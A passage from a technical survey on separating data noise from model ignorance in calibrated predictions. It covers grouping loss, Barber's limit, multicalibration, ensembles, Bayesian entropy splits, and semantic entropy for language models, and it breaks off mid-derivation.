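By the same reasoning, if a calibrated classifier predicts any other p, the average data noise in the level set can be anything from zero, when every f*(x) is 0 or 1, to H(p), when every f*(x) equals p. This range is widest at p = 0.5. It is 0 to 0.88 bits at 0.7 and only 0 to 0.08 bits at 0.99, so when a calibrated prediction is very confident, both noise and ignorance must be small on average.

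Foglia and colleagues study models that predict two labels for each input. If the two labels are drawn independently given the input, their covariance under a calibrated model equals the variance of f*(x) in the level set, which is 0 in case A, 0.25 in case B and 0.04 in case C. If the researcher has only one label per input and enters it twice, the covariance equals the total variance, which is 0.25 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

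### Using the scans as well

An analyst usually has the scans too, and could search them for a feature that separates the two halves in case B. But if no scan occurs twice, the analyst cannot tell noisy data from an ignorant model this way without making assumptions about f*(x).

Imagine two hospitals that label scans by coin flip. At the coin hospital, someone flips a coin when each patient arrives, so every f*(x) is 0.5, as in case A. At the list hospital, someone flipped a coin for every possible scan long ago, and a clerk looks up each patient's label in the list of results, so every f*(x) is 0 or 1, as in case B. The data differ only if the same scan arrives twice, because the list hospital always gives it the same label, while the coin hospital gives it a different one half the time. If no scan repeats, nobody can tell which hospital the data came from, even with every pixel and unlimited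 computing power.

Strictly, this is true only on average over all the lists the coin flips could have produced. A list might happen to assign a cast to every bright scan, which a simple test would detect. But a test that raises a false alarm at the coin hospital 5% of the time will detect the list hospital only 5% of the time, averaged over the lists.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) uses a similar construction to prove a limit on what data can establish about f*(x). The proof replaces the population with a long list of M inputs drawn from it, each with a fixed probability. When we draw n labelled inputs and a new one from the list, the probability of drawing any input twice is at most n²/M. For 1,000 scans and a list of a billion, this bound is 0.1%, and a longer list can make it arbitrarily small.

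Barber's theorem concerns confidence intervals. An algorithm receives n labelled inputs and one new input x, and returns an interval that should contain f*(x) at least 90% of the time. This must hold for every possible distribution of the data, but only on average over new inputs. Barber proves that any such interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the interval has to allow for the possibility that the data came from the list hospital, where f*(x) equals the label.

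An interval that must often reach 0 or 1 cannot be short when f*(x) is near 0.5. Barber's formula for the smallest possible average length gives 0.90 in case A and 0.83 in case C, and neither figure falls as n grows. In case A, an algorithm could do equally well without any data by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

In case B the smallest possible interval length is zero. If some method can learn which scans need a cast, Barber's procedure can use it to produce intervals whose length shrinks towards zero. So the data can show that f*(x) is mostly close to 0 or 1, but without assumptions they can never show that it is close to 0.5.

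The theorem has four conditions:

- The label has two classes.
- No single input has a positive probability, as with measurements on a continuous scale. Digital images are finite in number, but the argument holds approximately as long as repeats are very rare.
- The guarantee must hold for every distribution, including ones in which f*(x) jumps between neighbouring inputs.
- Each input has one label. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show that the limit no longer applies when researchers can collect two independent labels per input.

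### Patterns that nobody can compute

Barber's limit holds no matter how much computing power the analyst has. There is another limit when the scans do contain the answer but no feasible computation can extract it. For example, the need for a cast might be encoded in the pixels by something like a strong cipher.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, study this situation. They compare real labels Y with simulated labels Ỹ, which are drawn from the predictor's own probabilities. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if every test in the set satisfies

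|P(test accepts (X, Y)) − P(test accepts (X, Ỹ))| ≤ ε.

Suppose that in case C the scans with an f*(x) of 0.7 all come from children and the others from adults. A test could accept when the patient is a child and the label is "cast". It would accept 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time with real labels, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time with labels simulated from the constant 50% prediction. The gap of 0.10 shows that the classifier's constant prediction differs from f*(x).

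Dwork and colleagues' illustration corresponds to case B. Half the population has a true probability of 1 and half has 0, but no efficient computation can guess which half someone belongs to much better than chance. Predicting 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, and no better predictor can be computed efficiently. If the true probability f*(x) changed to 0.5 for everyone, observers with limited computing power would not notice.

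The guarantee is only as strong as the set of tests. If the set contained a test for every possible subset of inputs, only predictors close to f*(x) would pass, but most of those tests would be far too slow to run. For tests that use an input, its label and its prediction, Dwork and colleagues prove that a passing predictor always exists. The predictor's size need only be proportional to the size of the tests divided by ε², however complicated f*(x) is. A fairly simple predictor can therefore pass even if it is wrong about f*(x).

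Auditors can run stronger tests if they can also query the predictor on inputs they choose. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, there are populations for which no predictor of comparable size passes these tests. Dwork and colleagues take this as a reason to give auditors access to the algorithm, not just its past predictions.

### What assumptions and better models can reveal

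The list hospital is unusual because two almost identical scans there may have opposite labels. If f*(x) changes only gradually between similar scans, those scans act as approximate repeats. Neighbouring scans would then nearly always have the same label in case B, but their labels would differ half the time in case A.

This assumption helps less as the number of features grows. Barber cites a standard result that if f*(x) changes at a limited rate and there are d features, the error in estimating f*(x) from the nearest neighbours of x shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with 2 features, about 4,000 times as much with 10, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much with 100. If the inputs vary in only a few independent ways, that smaller number replaces d, and less data is needed. But we cannot confirm the smoothness assumption from the data, because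 the list hospital violates it and produces the same data.

If a second model has a lower Brier score, then part of the first model's score came from ignorance, not noise. This comparison does not require any assumption of smoothness. But if the second model also fails to separate the scans, that does not prove they are ambiguous, because a third model might separate them.

Separating more inputs can increase a model's expected loss when data are scarce. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives an example with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and make one prediction per leaf. A tree with a single leaf has no calibration error and a grouping loss of 0.15. A larger tree lowers the grouping loss only to 0.12, while its calibration error rises to 0.29 because each prediction is estimated from very few examples. The larger tree's expected loss is 0.75, compared with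 0.5 for the single leaf.

Additional features, such as a second X-ray from the side, may also separate scans that looked alike. But they change f*(x) itself, so a difference they reveal does not necessarily mean the model was ignorant about the original scans.

### Estimating grouping loss from single labels

Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to measure part of the grouping loss using ordinary test data. They take the cases that receive about the same prediction, split them into regions according to their features, and compare the label frequencies of the regions. Grouping loss is then the sum of two parts:

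grouping loss = variance between regions + average variance of f*(x) within regions.

The variance between regions can be estimated from one label per input, because it depends only on averages. It is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the other part of the loss, the variance within regions, cannot be negative.

In case C, a perfect split gives regions with cast rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the entire grouping loss. If the split puts only 80% of each kind into the right region, the rates are 0.62 and 0.38 and the lower bound is 0.014. In case A, every split gives rates close to 0.5 and a bound close to zero. In case B, a useless split also gives a bound close to zero.

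To find good regions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a decision tree to half of the test cases and measure the label frequencies on the other half. For neural networks, the tree uses the values in the network's second-to-last layer instead of raw pixels. They then correct for two errors that would make the bound too high:

- Label frequencies differ between regions by chance, which raises the apparent variance just as it raises binned ECE. The corrected estimator subtracts the expected size of this effect.
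- Putting different predictions into one bin creates differences that the classifier had in fact recognised. For a calibrated classifier with predictions spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a single bin over that range adds about 0.02. With 15 bins between 0 and 1, the addition is only about 0.0004. The method estimates this amount from a smooth calibration curve and subtracts it as well.

In simulations with a known f*(x), the corrected bound came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen cases per region.

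They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 pictures of the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated network, a small ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. A Vision Transformer with slightly higher accuracy had a lower estimated grouping loss. Results were similar on corrupted photographs, but the method found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

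Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They trained it on five of ten topics to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on the five topics left out of training and no evidence of it on the five used in training.

The positive findings are stronger evidence than the negative ones. If the regions differ, the network assigns the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right. A finding of no difference could mean either that the network has no grouping loss or that the tree failed to detect it. A tree that uses the second-to-last layer also cannot detect any distinction that was lost in earlier layers.

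### Why an upper bound is harder

An upper bound would have to limit the variance of f*(x) within the regions, which raises the original problem again. Suppose a split in the X-ray example finds regions with cast rates of 0.7 and 0.3. In the first region, f*(x) may be 0.7 for every scan, or 1 for 70% of the scans and 0 for the rest. The grouping loss is 0.04 if f*(x) is constant within each region and 0.25 if it is 0 or 1 for every scan.

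The list hospital rules out any general solution. Its grouping loss is 0.25 and the coin hospital's is zero, but without repeated scans their data look the same. An upper bound on the grouping loss that is valid without assumptions must therefore usually be at least 0.25 at both hospitals. This is no improvement on the refinement error, which is 0.25 at both and is already an upper bound on the grouping loss.

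The harm done by grouping loss depends on the decision being made as well as on the size of the loss. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves bounds on this harm and finds that grouping loss matters most when the calibrated prediction is close to the decision threshold. In case C, if a needless cast and a missing cast are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A doctor who sees only the prediction is then wrong half the time, while a doctor who knows f*(x) is wrong 30% of the time. If a missing cast is four times as bad as a needless one, the threshold falls to 20%. Both doctors then put a cast on every patient, so the grouping loss does no harm.

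### Multicalibration

A classifier can be required to be calibrated within groups as well as overall. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, sets this requirement for every group S in a chosen collection:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in S) ≈ p, for every prediction p and every group S.

The groups may overlap, and the collection can be very large, such as all groups that a small decision tree can define. In the version of case C where f*(x) is 0.7 for children and 0.3 for adults, the constant 50% prediction is calibrated overall but not among children, so the classifier fails if the collection includes the group "children".

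The usual way to achieve multicalibration is to find a group and a predicted value where the label frequency differs from the prediction, correct the prediction there, and repeat. Raising the prediction for children from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowering it for adults to 0.3 removes the grouping loss of 0.04. Every sizeable correction brings the predictions closer to f*(x) on average, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. If new features become available, the process can continue from the existing predictions with new groups.

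Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for tests with access to the input, the label and the prediction. Each collection of groups corresponds to a set of tests of similar complexity, and vice versa. A multicalibrated classifier therefore passes much more demanding tests than a classifier that is only calibrated, which has to pass only tests without access to the input.

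The check still covers only averages over groups in the collection. Adding smaller groups makes it stricter, but their label frequencies are noisier. The frequency in a group of ten ambiguous scans has a standard deviation of 0.16, and a group of one scan has only one label. If every group in the collection contains the two halves of case B in equal proportion, a constant prediction of 50% is multicalibrated there, just as in case A. Multicalibration can remove ignorance that is detectable in the chosen groups, but it does not estimate how much remains.

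## Do ensembles, Bayesian models and similar methods supply the missing split?

A calibrated prediction of 50% does not show whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from gaps in what the model has learned. Several popular methods are meant to separate these by making many predictions for the same input and measuring how much they disagree. If ten networks all give a wrist scan a 50% chance of needing a cast, the scan is presumably ambiguous. If five give it nearly 0% and five nearly 100%, the networks have presumably not learned to read it.

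Together, the predictions form a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

### Where the many predictions come from

A Bayesian model begins with a prior, which gives each possible setting θ of the model's parameters a probability before training. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior probability by the probability that θ assigns to the training labels, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Each θ makes its own prediction for a new scan, and that prediction is weighted by the posterior probability of θ.

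Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so practitioners use substitutes. Two are especially common:

- A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and the same training data. Only the random choices made during training differ, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Because training is expensive, most ensembles have only five to ten members.
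- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to limit overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same scan give different predictions.

Both methods treat their predictions as if they were random draws from a posterior. Evidential networks, which the next section discusses, output a second-order distribution directly.

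### Splitting the entropy

Write p_m for the list of probabilities from member m of an ensemble, and p̄ for the average over all M members, which is the ensemble's prediction. If member m were right, the expected log loss of p̄ would be

−Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k = H(p_m) + KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging the left side over the members replaces p_mk with p̄_k, which gives the entropy of p̄. Therefore

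H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members estimates data noise, because it is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which member was right. The average divergence estimates model ignorance. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. For a Bayesian posterior, averages weighted by the posterior replace the simple ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents this split as the standard one.

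Here is the result for three ensembles with two members each:

| Members' predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise estimate | Ignorance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

The numbers match those of cases A, B and C in the previous section, but those were the true probabilities of different scans, while these are the outputs of different models for one scan. The split is right only if the models' disagreement reflects how far the true probability is likely to be from the prediction.

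### The case for these methods

Under good conditions it does. Suppose all scans of one kind share a single unknown probability of needing a cast, and the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If half of the labels are "cast", the posterior changes as follows:

| Labels seen | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Noise estimate | Ignorance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
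| 10 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

The prediction is always 50%, but the ignorance estimate shrinks towards zero and the noise estimate approaches the correct value of 1 bit.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this result. For two classes, with p for the true probability and V for the variance of the posterior's predictions at an input, the mutual information is approximately

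V / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)) bits.

Since the variance V is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, doubling the data halves the ignorance estimate. The same variance gives a larger estimate when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, a variance of 0.01 corresponds to 0.03 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.9.

Jain and Bates also offer a justification for deep ensembles, which are not based on an exact posterior. They prove that when a model is refitted many times on randomly reweighted versions of its training data (the bootstrap), the disagreement among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. They then divide this disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the random choices in training. In their experiments with neural networks, the random choices accounted for most of the disagreement, and a deep ensemble captures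 that part.

The proofs assume that the model class contains f*, that the prior does not exclude it, and that the data can determine the parameters. If the first assumption fails, the split can be completely wrong. Suppose f*(x) is 1 for half of the scans and 0 for the other half, as in case B. The labels still look like coin flips, so the simple model above converges to 50%. After 100 labels it estimates its ignorance at 0.01 bits, when the true figure is 1 bit, and more labels bring the estimate closer to zero. A richer model class might contain the right pattern, but as the two-hospital example showed, the data cannot show that it does unless some inputs repeat.

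A calibration test does not settle whether a posterior is sound, either. *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) gives an example in which outcomes are normally distributed with an unknown mean θ and a variance of 1. The model's distribution for θ is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, so averaging over θ gives a normal prediction for each outcome with mean 0 and variance 2. If θ is really 0.5, which is quite probable under the model's distribution, 31% of outcomes fall below 0 instead of the predicted 50%, and the model fails the test. If the outcomes really have mean 0 and variance 2, the model passes, although no value of θ describes them. The failure shows that the averaged prediction does not fit the outcomes, but not that the model's uncertainty about θ was wrong.

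### What the two estimates measure

Even with a sound posterior, the two estimates may not mean what people think they mean. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the formula but argue that a measure of ignorance should be highest when ignorance is complete. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. A uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1, which usually represents complete ignorance, has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits, while a distribution that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1 has 1 bit, even though it rules out every value in between.

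Total entropy is the same in these two cases because it depends only on the average prediction, which is 0.5 in both. It is slightly lower, at 0.93 bits, for a distribution spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, because the average there is 0.65.

One can defend mutual information as a narrower measure of how much less uncertain the label would be if we learned its true probability. Under the uniform distribution, that probability may well be somewhere in the middle, so much uncertainty about the label would remain. On this reading, 0.28 bits is correct, and the mistake is to treat it as a measure of the model's total epistemic uncertainty.

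The objection to the noise estimate is harder to answer. Data noise is a property of f*(x), but the average entropy depends on how the posterior weights each possible value. Under a uniform posterior, the estimate is 0.72 bits whether the true noise is 0 bits or 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. It is therefore least reliable when the model's uncertainty about f*(x) is greatest, which is when people most need to distinguish that uncertainty from noise.

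### How strongly the estimates correlate

If the split worked, some images would score high on noise and low on ignorance, and others the reverse. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) looked for this pattern in twelve methods that produce second-order predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They computed the rank correlation between the two estimates (1 if both put the images in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated). The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

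Some correlation is to be expected, because the two estimates add up to the entropy of the average prediction and so must both be small when that prediction is very confident. Ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, so a network's epistemic uncertainty about them is likely to be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure this unavoidable part of the correlation by comparing the networks' epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

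*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) objects that a high correlation may only reflect a data set in which noise and ignorance occur together. It argues that it is better to test whether each estimate responds only to its own source of uncertainty. It cites a benchmark of this kind in which deep ensembles with the standard split did best, but no method fully passed. The two benchmarks differ more in how they measure the problem than in whether they find one.

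Mucsányi and colleagues did find two nearly unrelated scores, with a correlation of 0.15, by taking them from different methods. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary network, and the other was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement, as a measure of ignorance should be. But the researchers had trained it to detect corruptions of exactly the strength used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength level.

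No method estimated noise well. The rank correlation between estimated noise and human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all of them, and the ordinary network did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

### Bias that looks like noise

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the models make different errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, examine what happens when they all make the same one. They use networks that predict a number, outputting a mean f̂(x) and a variance s(x) for each input. Training minimizes the average of

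(y − f̂(x))² / (2s(x)) + ln(s(x)) / 2.

For a fixed f̂(x), the best s(x) is the average squared error at x. If the true mean is f(x) and the true noise variance is σ²(x), that is

s(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))².

The network's noise estimate therefore includes its own squared error. Suppose the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 1, and every member of an ensemble predicts 12. Each member will learn a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The usual split for numerical predictions takes the average of the learned variances as noise and the variance of the predicted means as ignorance. Here it gives 5 for noise and 0 for ignorance, when the correct values are 1 and 4.

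Shared errors of this kind are common because most networks use techniques against overfitting, which pull all members towards the same simple functions. To show the effect, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with a noise variance of x⁴.

For x below 0.4, the curve is hard to learn but there is almost no noise. For larger x, the curve is smooth and the noise is strong. A good method should therefore attribute uncertainty to lack of knowledge on the left and to noise on the right. A deep ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the curve on the left, but it estimated substantial noise there and little uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

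The same experiment tests how much of the variation between possible models each method captures. As a reference, the researchers trained 200 networks, with 10 random starts on each of 20 fresh data sets. The table shows each method's ignorance estimate, which is the variance of the predicted means, and its average bias, the typical distance between the predicted and the true curve. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation both approximate a Bayesian posterior.

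| Method | Ignorance estimate, 100 examples | Ignorance estimate, 500 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
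| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference. Its members all share one training set, so their disagreement cannot show how the predictions would change with a different one. The estimate also leaves out the bias of 0.147, whose square, 0.022, is about three times the ensemble's estimate of 0.007.

This seems to conflict with Jain and Bates's finding that random choices in training account for most of the ignorance. The two studies used different tasks and different standards of comparison. Jain and Bates reweighted one data set, while Jiménez and colleagues drew new ones. In the table, the bootstrap ensemble falls as far short of the reference as the deep ensemble does, so the shortfall could easily go unnoticed in a comparison with the bootstrap.

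Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating ignorance estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. The results support this advice for deep ensembles and dropout, but not for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or the Laplace approximation, which gave estimates that were far too high.

### Far from the training data

Ignorance should also increase when an input is unlike anything in the training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested this with six two-class methods on artificial data with a known f*(x). Four used neural networks: a deep ensemble, a variant of it, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. The other two were a Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model that defines a prior over whole functions, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the inputs are distributed.

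The inputs were points on a plane, and f*(x) depended only on the distance from the centre. Most points lay within a distance of about 30. All six methods were fairly well calibrated there. The researchers then tested them at distances between 700 and 1,000:

- The neural methods mostly gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no disagreement between their predictions.
- The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty.
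- The Dirichlet process mixture also reported high uncertainty, although its probability drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew.

The networks' confident answer happened to be right in one of the study's two data sets. In the other, it was wrong, because the formula that generated the data makes the opposite class almost certain at those distances. Nothing in the training data could have distinguished the two cases.

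Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks built from the most common kind of unit become linear far from the data, and softmax turns their ever larger scores into probabilities near 0 or 1. If every member of an ensemble extrapolates in the same direction, they all agree. The Gaussian process does better because its prior pulls predictions back to 0.5 where there are no data. That pull is an assumption, so the predictions would be just as uncertain if the pattern did continue beyond the data.

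This is a toy problem, and real inputs are rarely so remote. But it shows that a model can be calibrated on ordinary test data and have a low ignorance estimate even when its predictions are worthless.

### Repairs

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that mutual information compares each model with the average prediction as though the average were true, when any of the individual models might be true instead. They propose averaging the divergences between all pairs of models. This raises the ignorance estimate from 0.12 to 0.24 bits for members that output 0.3 and 0.7, and from 0.28 to 0.72 bits for the uniform distribution. But for members that output 0 and 1 the estimate is infinite, so complete ignorance still does not receive the highest value.

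They tested the measure by using it to pick out unusual images. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image receives a higher value than an ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. With Monte Carlo dropout, the new measure raised the score from 0.682 to 0.720 on images of objects outside the network's classes, and from 0.829 to 0.860 on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. With an ensemble of separately pretrained networks, the score barely changed on the first set, from 0.717 to 0.718, and fell slightly on the second, from 0.890 to 0.880. For that ensemble, the noise estimate alone scored 0.696 and 0.879, almost as well as the ignorance estimates, which again suggests that the standard split does not cleanly separate noise from ignorance.

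The proposal leaves the noise estimate unchanged, so it cannot correct bias that the models have learned as noise. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts an ensemble's estimates of noise and ignorance separately after training, instead of using one temperature for both. This can correct the overall size of each estimate, but the members' outputs are still the method's only source of information about an individual input.

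*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds information from outside the ensemble by training a separate output to predict how much human annotators disagree. The output's correlation with actual disagreement was about 0.78 regardless of ensemble size. Without this output, the model's noise estimate had little connection with human disagreement. The method requires several labels per input, which a later section discusses.

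### Sampling several answers from a language model

Large language models are expensive to train more than once, so most estimates of their uncertainty come from one model that answers the same question several times. Semantic entropy, the best-known example, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" count as one, and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten mean Canberra, it is zero.

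*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that semantic entropy is a reasonable guide to a model's ignorance when a question has one right answer, and therefore no data noise. The paper defines ignorance as the divergence KL(p* ‖ p) between the true distribution of answers p* and the model's distribution p. With one right answer, this is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. A semantic entropy of 0.88 bits over two answers means that neither has a probability above 0.7, so the ignorance is at least −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 bits. Low entropy does not guarantee low ignorance, because a model can give the same false answer every time. But if the model's average loss is small, such confident errors cannot happen often.

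*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) places more emphasis on those repeated false answers. It argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and that users may mistake agreement for evidence that the answers are correct.

When a question has several right answers, even high entropy no longer guarantees ignorance. As with the X-ray classifier, a 50–50 prediction involves no ignorance if the true distribution is also 50–50, but 1 bit of ignorance if only one answer is right. Ensembles have the same problem. If one model is certain of the first answer and another is certain of the second, their mutual information is 1 bit, even though their average matches a 50–50 truth exactly.

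The ensemble result depends on defining ignorance as the actual error of the average prediction. Under that definition, ignorance is zero whenever the average is right, even if the two models being averaged contradict each other and their average is arguably right only by luck.

### Tests on questions with several right answers

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of answers. They took two existing question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated p* by counting how often each answer appears together with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia. They used a second model to check that the passages stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They obtained 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison,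 they used TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer.

They tested six versions of open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the probability that an estimate correctly ranks two questions by the model's true ignorance, and 0.5 is chance:

| Estimate | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
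| Mutual information of three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On MAQA, mutual information was no better than guessing. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates ranked the questions in the wrong order more often than the right one, so a higher value tended to indicate less ignorance.

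The counts are a debatable standard of truth. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the counts give heat, fuel and oxygen about a third each. A model that always answers "oxygen" is correct every time, but it has extremely high epistemic uncertainty under this definition. The results held when the researchers varied the estimated distributions, but these results concern how closely a model matches a distribution, not how often its answers are wrong.

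Goloburda and colleagues tested the latter in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). They wrote 539 questions in three versions each. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is so vague that the right response is to ask what the user means. Human annotators checked every question. The study then compared 16 uncertainty estimates on five models, including GPT-4.1, by discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty first. A score of 1 means that an estimate discards the wrong answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The table shows averages over the five models:

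| Estimate | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and vague questions mixed | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density combines the answers' probabilities with how closely the answers agree in meaning. On average, all 16 estimates got worse when the questions had several right answers, though a few improved slightly on individual models. The estimates remained well above chance, unlike many of the scores in Tomov and colleagues' study. This difference is plausible because telling right answers from wrong ones is easier than measuring the distance from a whole distribution.

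The two kinds of ambiguity distorted the uncertainty estimates in opposite directions. If an open question has four equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets only 25%, and a correct answer looks like a guess. The models almost never asked for clarification of vague questions. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the uncertainty estimates were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A single threshold for "too uncertain" would therefore reject good answers to open questions and accept unfounded answers to vague ones.

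Most of these models are now well behind the best ones. In a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the estimates that don't need token probabilities got worse in the same way.

### Clarifying the question

Unlike other kinds of ambiguity, vague wording can be fixed by making the question precise and asking it again. If the answers then agree, the wording was the problem. If they still differ and the question has one right answer, the model probably does not know it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used this to check a method in which a language model reads several sampled answers and judges why they disagree. Clarification reduced uncertainty most where the method had attributed the disagreement to ambiguity, and least where it had attributed it to gaps in knowledge. In one test of Llama 3 8B, uncertainty on the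 ambiguous questions fell from 1.87 to 1.18, so much of it remained.

Clarification does not help with a question like the one about the fire triangle, which is clear but has three right answers. An uncertainty estimate for such questions has to account for how much variety to expect in the answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about whether a question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure tested. But the paper's method for inferring ambiguity had to be trained on questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

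## Can a model's stated ignorance be checked or rewarded using single labels?

A proper scoring rule needs only one label per input to reward a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. A second-order prediction also expresses how uncertain the forecaster is about those probabilities. To reward honesty about that uncertainty, we would need a loss L(R, y) that scores a reported second-order distribution R against a label y and is lowest, on average, when R matches the forecaster's belief. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) looks for such a loss and concludes that none seems to exist.

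### Why no loss rewards honesty about ignorance

A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose a forecaster's belief gives label 1 an average probability of m, and the forecaster reports R. The expected loss is

m · L(R, 1) + (1 − m) · L(R, 0).

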